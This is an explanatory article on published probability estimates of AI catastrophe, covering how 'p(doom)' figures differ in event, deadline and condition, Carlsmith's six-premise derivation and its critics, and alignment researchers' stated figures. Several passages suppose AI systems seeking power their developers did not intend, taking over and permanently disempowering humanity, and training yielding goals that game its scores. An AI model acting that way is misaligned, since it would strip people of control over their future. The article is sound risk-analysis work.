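# Published probability estimates of AI catastrophe and their stated bases

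## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe refer to?

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders have published probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. People in the field call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The published values run from almost zero to almost 100%, and journalists often print them side by side, although most of the people who gave them were answering different questions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) Unlike Hubinger, many people who give a number specify neither an event nor a deadline.

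The term "p(doom)" probably goes back to Tim Tyler, a programmer, who used it in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main online forum of the "rationalists", a community with a long interest in reasoning and AI risk. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and he suspected that doom sells. He was writing about catastrophe in general rather than AI in particular, and his examples included the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as a rationalist in-joke that became prominent in 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI development. In the same year, OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous computer scientists began to warn the public. By then, most people who used the term were referring to AI.

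### Degrees of belief

P(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Measuring a frequency requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases to count, as an insurer counts house fires. Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no direct cases to count. One can instead count the extinctions of other species, or past events that killed large numbers of people, but AISafety.info, in *What is "p(doom)"?*, advises treating the resulting rates with some skepticism.

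The same explainer defines the number through a bet. Someone who gives a sports team a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. This means risking £4 to win £1, which is fair only at 20%, where the expected gain (0.8 × £1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £4). If humans went extinct, nobody could collect the winnings. The bet still defines what the speaker means by 20%, but gives no way to check whether the speaker was right.

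A stated probability of AI catastrophe is usually a personal judgement, not the output of a formal model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, notes that no standard method exists and that each figure depends on how fast its author thinks AI will develop, how hard they think alignment is and how well they think governments will cope. The same person may give a different figure a month later without having learned anything new. Numbers can still expose disagreements that words hide. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was about 15%, while other people who call themselves optimists mean less than 1%.

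A stated probability can also reflect either a person's own reasoning alone or the view they reach after taking into account informed people who disagree. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads to 60%, her colleagues mostly say 10%, and she settles on 30%. Either 60% or 30% would be an honest answer to "what is your p(doom)?". But averaging the 30% with her colleagues' estimates would count their opinions twice, because she has already taken them into account.

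Surveys report a mean or a median, and the choice matters more here than in most polling. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, or average, is 20%. If the highest answer were 32% instead of 82%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would still be 5%.

Answers tend to be lopsided, since nobody can go below zero and a minority goes very high. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey in which the median answer for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered more than 25%, with some at 100%. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean of all the answers, including the high ones, suits a reader who considers every respondent equally likely to be right and wants a single probability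 to act on.

### One sentence, many claims

To understand the statement "my p(doom) is 20%", a listener needs to know what event the speaker means, by what deadline, under what condition, and what the speaker counts as caused by AI. The condition often involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most or all intellectual work (definitions differ), or superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. Here are five possible meanings of the statement.

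| Event | Deadline | Condition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | 2036 | None | Any use or failure of AI |
| Every human dies | 2100 | Someone builds superintelligence | AI with aims its developers did not intend |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | None | AI, including people who misuse it |
| Humans survive but lose control over their future for good | None | AGI arrives | AI systems, or a small group that controls them |
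| "Things go really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Combining four events, three deadlines, three conditions and two rules about causes gives 72 possible readings of a stated probability. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) argues that people should drop the term and distinguishes several of its meanings: death within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after AGI, death shortly after superintelligence, and "like 10 other things". He also points out that people who dispute these claims are arguing over different questions. Depending on the claim, they may disagree about whether language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can become AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or how hard a superintelligence would be to align. Simon Fraser University's chart of individual estimates, *Published p(doom) estimates,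 grouped by epistemic position*, carries a warning against direct comparison for much the same reason.

The event that an estimate refers to causes the most confusion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe", which Toby Ord, following Nick Bostrom, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain control over their future. Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, observes that two people can give the same probability of doom, or p(doom), even though one expects AI to strip human bodies for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may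 live very well. Preventing these two outcomes plausibly takes different measures. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare were rising fast.

A reader of King's essay made up a conversation to show how different definitions of doom can mislead people. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, by which she means disempowerment. Bob, who takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone, gives 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. But Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, and he accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Alice can't tell from the numbers they exchanged that she and Bob agree almost completely about what will happen and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

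Some of these events contain others. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so a consistent person cannot give extinction the higher probability. The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the event in several large forecasting studies, fits less neatly. If AI killed 99.999% of people, about 80,000 would remain: a global catastrophe on a vast scale, though not extinction. Humanity might also recover from losing a tenth of its members, or lose its future without any mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) handles this by splitting the existential probability into two branches that cannot overlap. Write C for the catastrophe, E for the existential outcome, and P(E | C) for the probability of E given that C happens:

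P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C)

A hypothetical forecaster might think that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that 30% of such catastrophes would end in permanent ruin, which makes a 3% chance of ruin through catastrophe. If the forecaster also sees a 4% chance of ruin without any catastrophe, because humans gradually lose control as their institutions change, the total chance of ruin is 7%. The forecaster could then truthfully answer "10%" to an interviewer who asks about catastrophe and "7%" to one who asks about permanent ruin.

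### Deadlines

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that expert predictions were often too vague for anyone to hold the experts to account. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Harford concedes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone dies. Tetlock now takes part in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The forecasters and the event are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference between the upper limits comes from the later deadline.

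Writers sometimes change an estimate's deadline without noticing. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates the estimate as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which is about six years too early.

To see how much time alone can do, suppose that the risk is a constant 10% in every decade that humanity lives to see. The chance of surviving one decade is 0.9, and the chance of surviving n decades in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times. The risk over the whole period is therefore

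1 − 0.9ⁿ

A constant risk of 10% per decade, starting in 2026, gives a cumulative risk of 10% by 2036, 19% by 2046, 41% by 2076 and about 54% by 2100, which is 7.4 decades away. Adding 10 points per decade would give 74% by 2100, which is too high because the risk in a later decade applies only if humanity got through the earlier ones. Conversely, a 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 3% per decade. On this assumption, an estimate of 10% by 2036 is much more pessimistic than one of 20% by 2100.

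That assumption is doubtful for AI, however. Someone may expect nearly all the danger to fall in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, after which humanity has either lost or learned to build such systems safely. That person might say 10% by 2036 and only 13% by 2100. Another person, who expects superintelligence in the 2050s, might say 1% by 2036 and 30% by 2100. Converting an estimate from one deadline to another therefore requires knowing how the person who made it spreads the risk over time.

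Other estimates have no deadline. King reports, with some hesitation, that the podcast host Lex Fridman uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills humanity. If the risk per year is constant, however small above zero, that chance approaches 100% as the years accumulate.

### What counts as caused by AI

Axios describes two broad routes to disaster, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The first is usually called misuse and the second misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. AISafety.info notes that some people count only misalignment in their p(doom), while others count every existential risk from powerful AI, including misuse. A third possible route is power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. An estimate that covers only misalignment would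 exclude this case, because the AI would be working as its owners wished.

It is harder to decide whether to count deaths that AI causes indirectly, such as those in a war between two great powers over who would lead in AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on how states could ensure that agreements about AI are kept, guesses that respondents to AI risk surveys probably exclude such a war.

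Some p(doom) figures include dangers unrelated to AI. A reader of King's essay asked how to count existential risks from other sources, and King agreed that a speaker could report a high p(doom) out of fear of bioterrorism and a listener would take it as a worry about AI. The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids this ambiguity by stating at the outset that he means extinction by AI, not extinction in general (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). The difference can be large. The AI forecasters that Harford cites put the risk of catastrophe from all causes by 2050 at 8.5%, against less than 5% from AI.

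AI might prevent disasters as well as cause them. Another of King's readers offered a toy model with a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom and a 15% chance that it averts one, and asked what single number could express that. One option is the 5%, which describes the harm AI might do. The other is AI's net effect on humanity's overall chances, which also counts the averted dooms and is favourable in this model. Most people who state a p(doom) appear to mean the first.

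### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate is the probability of the event by a date, all things considered, including the chance that nobody ever builds powerful AI. A conditional estimate is the probability of the event if something else holds. The rule that connects them is the law of total probability. For superintelligence it reads:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe | not built)

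Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2060, and a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2060 if someone does. Multiplying the two gives 20%. She also sees a 2% chance that weaker AI causes a catastrophe by 2060 if no one builds superintelligence. That adds 0.5 × 2%, or one percentage point, for a total of 21%. She could accurately tell a journalist either "40%", her estimate if superintelligence is built, or "21%", her overall estimate. Both figures count only catastrophes that happen by 2060, so they would exclude one in 2065 even if it came from superintelligence built in 2059. She would need a higher conditional figure to include every catastrophe that follows from building superintelligence.

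Run in the other direction, the arithmetic shows how little an unconditional number reveals by itself. Leave weaker AI aside and take three people who all say 20%:

| Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Implied chance of catastrophe if so |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 22% |

The person in the top row thinks that superintelligence would very likely be fatal but probably won't arrive in time. The person in the bottom row is almost sure that it will arrive and expects people to handle it well. Despite these disagreements, they have the same p(doom). There is also no convention about whether to give a conditional or an unconditional probability. *Quick polls on AGI doom* defines P(doom) as the probability of doom given AGI, while Hubinger attached no condition to his remark.

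A probability can be conditional on how developers build superintelligence, as well as on whether they build it. Suppose the researcher above thinks catastrophe is 60% likely if developers use today's methods and 10% likely if they first find a safer one. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will use today's methods, her estimates combine to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%, the figure she started with. Someone who hears the 60% but misses the condition will think she is much more pessimistic than she is. Giving only the 40% leaves out that she attributes most of the risk to today's methods.

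Another common condition is that governments do not intervene, and this is the one speakers most often leave unstated. An overall estimate includes the speaker's guess about what governments will do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes a figure from survey respondents' overall estimates, but its argument depends on the probability of catastrophe if states fail to coordinate. That probability would presumably be higher, because the respondents' estimates allow for the possibility of coordination. The size of the difference depends on the respondent. For example, an overall 20% could combine a 50% chance of strict regulation that leaves a 4% risk with a 50% chance of no regulation and a 36% risk.

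One commenter on Hanania's article remarks that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their low estimates don't show that regulation is unnecessary, because the estimates are low on the assumption that governments will act.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A p(doom) of 20% means a 20% chance that the catastrophe happens, not a 20% chance that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, though the word "doom" can suggest the latter. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that people treat the number as a fact of nature, like the Planck constant, when it could rise or fall dramatically depending on how people respond to the risk.

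People's response to AI risk is partly a response to the forecasts. If an engineer says a dam will probably fail this winter, the town may drain the reservoir. The dam then holds and the forecast looks wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened with a full reservoir. Similarly, if people act on a high estimate of AI catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes less likely than the forecaster said.

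A forecaster can try to allow in advance for how people will react to her estimate. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody reacts, and that for every 10 percentage points of risk she announces, governments take measures that remove 5. If she announces 40%, the measures remove 20 points and the true risk falls to 20%. For her announcement to be accurate after people react, she has to say about 27%, because that prompts measures worth about 13 points, and 40 minus 13 is 27. She could therefore honestly report 40% as her estimate conditional on nobody reacting, or about 27% as her unconditional estimate.

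The effect can also be the opposite. A company leader who publicly gives a low chance that rival firms will slow down also signals that his own firm will not, which gives those rivals another reason to hurry.

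## How is a number derived when its author shows the working?

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come without a derivation. Of the authors who show their working, some multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises, others count similar past events, and a few run simulations over a range of inputs. Many also move their result towards other informed people's estimates.

### Multiplying premises

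*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) contains the derivation that others have reworked most often. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 through one route, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have and humans permanently lose control. The estimate excludes misuse. He splits the route into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

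| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
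| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first probability comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that is safe in all circumstances, but it may be much easier to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many failures before release. He puts the fourth at 65% because he expects less responsible developers to release risky systems anyway and their rivals to follow. The fifth is lower because a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far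 short of the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the product a lot. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 50% increases the result from 5% to 8%, and lowering both to 30% reduces it to about 3%. Lowering each of the first five by ten percentage points gives just under 2%, and raising each by the same amount gives 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

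In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reason and left the six original probabilities in the text. If the other five probabilities stay the same, an earlier arrival of powerful AI can't fully explain the increase, because the product would reach only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain.

### Other people's numbers for the same premises

Open Philanthropy also asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it acknowledged that the claims were imprecise but said it preferred rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median was about 3%, but three estimates of 30% or more raised the mean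 to about 17%.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, to estimate probabilities for the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares their medians with his original numbers and those of five reviewers.

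| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
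| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% using their medians and 21% using his estimates. They were far more optimistic about the last three, at 0.5% against his 25%. They thought it fairly likely that someone would be able to build such systems and find them hard to align, but they expected people to contain the damage. Part of the gap comes from the question of whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith remarks is largely about ethics. The superforecasters put this at 40%, against his 95%.

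The two reviewers who estimated 2% had nearly opposite reasons. David Wallace, a philosopher, doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070. The anonymous reviewer was fairly sure that someone would be able to, but thought a trillion-dollar failure unlikely. If such systems arrived tomorrow and both reviewers kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to about 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would barely change.

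In response to supplementary questions from Good Judgment, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 40% seems hard to reconcile with the 80% they gave the first premise. The two questions define the technology differently, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap.

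### The multiple stage fallacy

The main objection to Carlsmith's method is the "multiple stage fallacy", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities to any single step, so an author who splits an event into enough steps will get a low number whatever the evidence. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and someone who never goes above 80% on any step cannot get a total above 26% for six.

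A subtler problem is that each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened, and people find this hard to imagine. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three safeguards fails 90% of the time, and if it is easy, each fails 10% of the time. Taken alone, every safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the first failure is itself strong evidence that alignment is hard. The second safeguard then has an 82% chance of failing and the third, after two failures, 89%. The correct product is

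0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36%

which is almost three times the naive answer.

The conclusion can also come true when one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. He would add a percentage point or two to his own estimate for the scenarios the premises miss.

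Soares thinks the omission matters much more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. His own version has three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid catastrophe. If safety takes four achievements, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of reaching it is 41%. With the question framed this way, the same reluctance to give high probabilities makes the future look worse rather than better.

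When Carlsmith posted the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim into parts has its own danger, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also tried the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

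The other respondents provide a somewhat better check. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the number they would have given directly. Their median probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who cited the fallacy in his review, gave premise probabilities that multiply to 44% but an overall figure of 65%. In both cases the product is lower than the overall figure, as expected if the objection is right. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the product of the medians for each premise need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products. Most of the other reviewers gave overall figures that match their products, so they had probably just multiplied.

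More recent derivations still multiply probabilities. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats the ways humanity might survive as layers of protection, all of which must fail before catastrophe follows. Someone with no idea whether the layers will hold might give each of four layers a 50% chance of failing, which makes the probability of catastrophe about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the probability under this kind of ignorance is higher than it first seems because of how the layers relate to one another. He also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't, and thinks layered models blur the two. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano have also published breakdowns of their estimates.

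### Counting past catastrophes

A forecaster can also start from how often comparable events have happened. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, did this in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, because he thinks detailed stories about the future are usually too specific to be probable. He combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and calculated the share of the world's population each event killed. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the historical rate of such events at about 2% per year.

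Deaths of 10% or more are too rare to count in the same way, so Steinhardt extrapolated. In his data, the probability of a catastrophe is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people killed. Ten times the deaths therefore means a tenth of the frequency, or 0.2% per year. Over 25 years this comes to

25 × 0.002 = 5%

At this rate we would expect about one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. The records are also patchy. Catastrophes appear to become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, but Steinhardt suspects this is mostly because people recorded more of them.

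None of these events involved AI. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10% over the same 25 years, twice the base rate. That figure is his own judgement, though history informs it. He also studied the extinctions of other species and found that the worst killers tended to copy themselves, adapt quickly or act in coordinated groups, as AI systems might. But no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, which he counts as a reason for a lower estimate.

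The choice of reference class can change the answer enormously. The fossil record suggests that a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year, which would give humans less than a 0.01% chance of dying out by 2100. But about a third of mammal species disappeared between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, while humans were spreading across the world. A pessimist will say that superintelligence is more like the arrival of humans than an average stretch of prehistory.

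Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried many reference classes, including product recalls, asteroid strikes and the species that died out after humans arrived. His starting estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070 from superhuman AI, and from 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise.

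One of his classes consists of earlier inventions that people might have feared would end humanity. None of them did, but zero cases out of n doesn't establish a probability of zero. Freitas Groff used a standard statistical assumption (a Beta prior with both parameters at 0.5) under which the chance that the next such invention is fatal comes to

0.5 / (n + 1)

After twenty harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one is harmful would be 2.4%; after eighty, it would be 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on how many inventions the author counts and on what the author assumes before looking at any of them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI.

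### Simulating a range of inputs

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered $500,000 to anyone who could change its mind about AI risk. It put the chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if someone develops AGI by 2070, and a winning analysis had to move this estimate to 7% or 35%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Alex Bates posted under the name Froolow, argued for 1.6%.

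Bates surveyed people interested in AI risk about premises like Carlsmith's, combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts, and multiplied the probabilities within each one. About a third of the results were below 1%, more than half were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

The typical result falls below the average because multiplication makes the results lopsided. Suppose there are three premises, and each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

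| Premises at 90% | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The products of the eight combinations average 12.5%, although seven of them are lower than that. The combination in which everything goes wrong accounts for nearly three quarters of the average.

Bates reached 1.6% with another kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n probabilities, and converts the result back to a probability. For 1% and 49% it gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 25%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a member of FTX's foundation used this example to argue that the ordinary average is the right one for making decisions. In the example, a bettor's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or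 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The bettor would win a quarter of the time and gain $5 per bet on average, but someone who relied on the 9% figure would turn the bet down.

Both sides agreed that the geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool the forecasts of equally informed people. They disagreed about whether the survey answers still counted as such forecasts after the simulation had mixed them. The simulation can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about recovery, producing a synthetic forecast that perhaps neither would accept. Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the full distribution, because two risks with the same average can justify different spending.

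The commenter also had a counterexample to this. A 10% risk could be an even mixture of 9.9% and 10.1%, or of 1% and 19%. Both descriptions are equally true of the same risk, so a wide spread matters only if it tracks something that people could find out or change. The second mixture is useful to know about if further research could show whether the risk is 1% or 19%, but otherwise it is equivalent to the first.

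Bates's simulation varied the model's inputs but kept its structure. Bates later changed the structure too, so that the outcome depended on which came first, a solution to alignment or a catastrophe. This lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7% without making any premise more optimistic.

### Moving towards other people's estimates

All these methods give a researcher's own impression. A researcher reaches an all-things-considered view by also weighing the opinions of people who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has publicly given both kinds of figure.

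No formula determines how far Carlsmith should have moved toward the superforecasters' estimate. If he had taken his revised estimate as 10% and given equal weight to their 1%, the ordinary average would have been 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds about 3%. He moved only somewhat, because he hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

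The last of these reasons is sound up to a point. Suppose Carlsmith had given a 70% chance that the superforecasters' estimates would be lower than his and a 30% chance that they would be higher, and that a higher result would have raised his estimate by 7 points. A lower result should then have reduced it by 3, because the expected change has to be zero (0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3). Otherwise he could have predicted which way his estimate would move on average, and should have moved it in advance. Carlsmith accepts this reasoning. He didn't write down a forecast beforehand, but thinks he would have expected lower numbers, in which case seeing them called for only a small change.

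Adjusting for other people's views can also raise an estimate. Kokotajlo's review included an argument from "minimal deference to pessimists". Someone who gives 20% weight to people who say 90% can't end up below 18%, even if everyone else says 0%. The result depends on whose views one counts, and Carlsmith notes that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for worrying about it.

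### What a derivation can justify

Anyone who accepts the conditional probability of each premise must accept a probability of catastrophe at least as high as their product, and two people who reach different totals can see which premises they disagree on. But multiplying doesn't supply the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith's first premise probably has the most data behind it, since forecasters have studied the arrival of powerful AI for years. Even so, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this field has no resolved forecasts for checking calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the large surveys of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. No comparable body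 of work supports the later premises, which concern how well people would respond to a dangerous system.

Past catastrophes are good evidence that events can kill a large share of humanity, and a forecaster whose figure is far from the base rate should explain why. But past catastrophes can't show how much risk AI adds, so Steinhardt had to supply that part himself. A simulation shows how widely the respondents differ and which premises affect the result most. It doesn't reduce a 10% risk for someone who has to act before learning which respondent is right.

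Adjusting an estimate towards other people's is reasonable when they have evidence or skill the forecaster lacks and haven't already adjusted towards each other. If ten researchers all move halfway to their group's average, the average stays the same and their estimates end up half as far apart, although none of them has learned anything new about AI.

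## What numbers do alignment researchers give, and on what basis?

Alignment researchers give some of the highest published probabilities of AI catastrophe, but they disagree widely, and few of them are estimating the same thing. The table lists the best-known figures, including a few from people who write about AI risk more broadly, such as the philosopher William MacAskill and the blogger Scott Alexander. A dash means the figure is usually quoted without that detail.

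| Who and when | Figure | Event and deadline | Condition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI, 2025 | Above 95% | Everyone dies; no deadline | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Developers can't control which goals training produces |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2025 | 70–80% | "Doom"; no deadline | — | Superintelligence may come before anyone can align it |
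| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, mostly within ten years of powerful AI | None | Nobody knows how hard the problem is |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Irreversibly bad future within ten years of powerful AI | None | Takeover, war and other mistakes during rapid change |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover; no exact deadline | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Training rewards high scores, however a model gets them |
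| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2026 | 35% | AI takeover within ten years | None | — |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, 2023 | 10–90% | — | — | — |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, 2022 | 10–90% | AI takeover; no deadline | Very powerful AI arrives soon | The evidence doesn't justify confidence either way |
| Alex Turner, formerly at Google DeepMind | 25% | — | — | Technical alignment is going better than expected |
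| Scott Alexander, 2025 | About 20% | — | — | Ordinary training may produce aligned AI |
| William MacAskill, 2025 | 1–40% | AI takeover; no deadline | None | Many partial measures would each lower the risk |

### A claim about present methods

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The method matters because today's developers don't write an AI system's goals into its code. They adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, and many different goals could lead to the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to be incompatible with human survival, and they expect people to get no second attempt. Their claim doesn't cover methods that let developers choose and check a system's goals, or a world that bans superintelligence, which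 is the policy they recommend.

Their overall probability of catastrophe could therefore be well below 95%, depending on how likely they think a ban is. For instance, Soares's unconditional estimate for the period up to 2070 was just over 77%.

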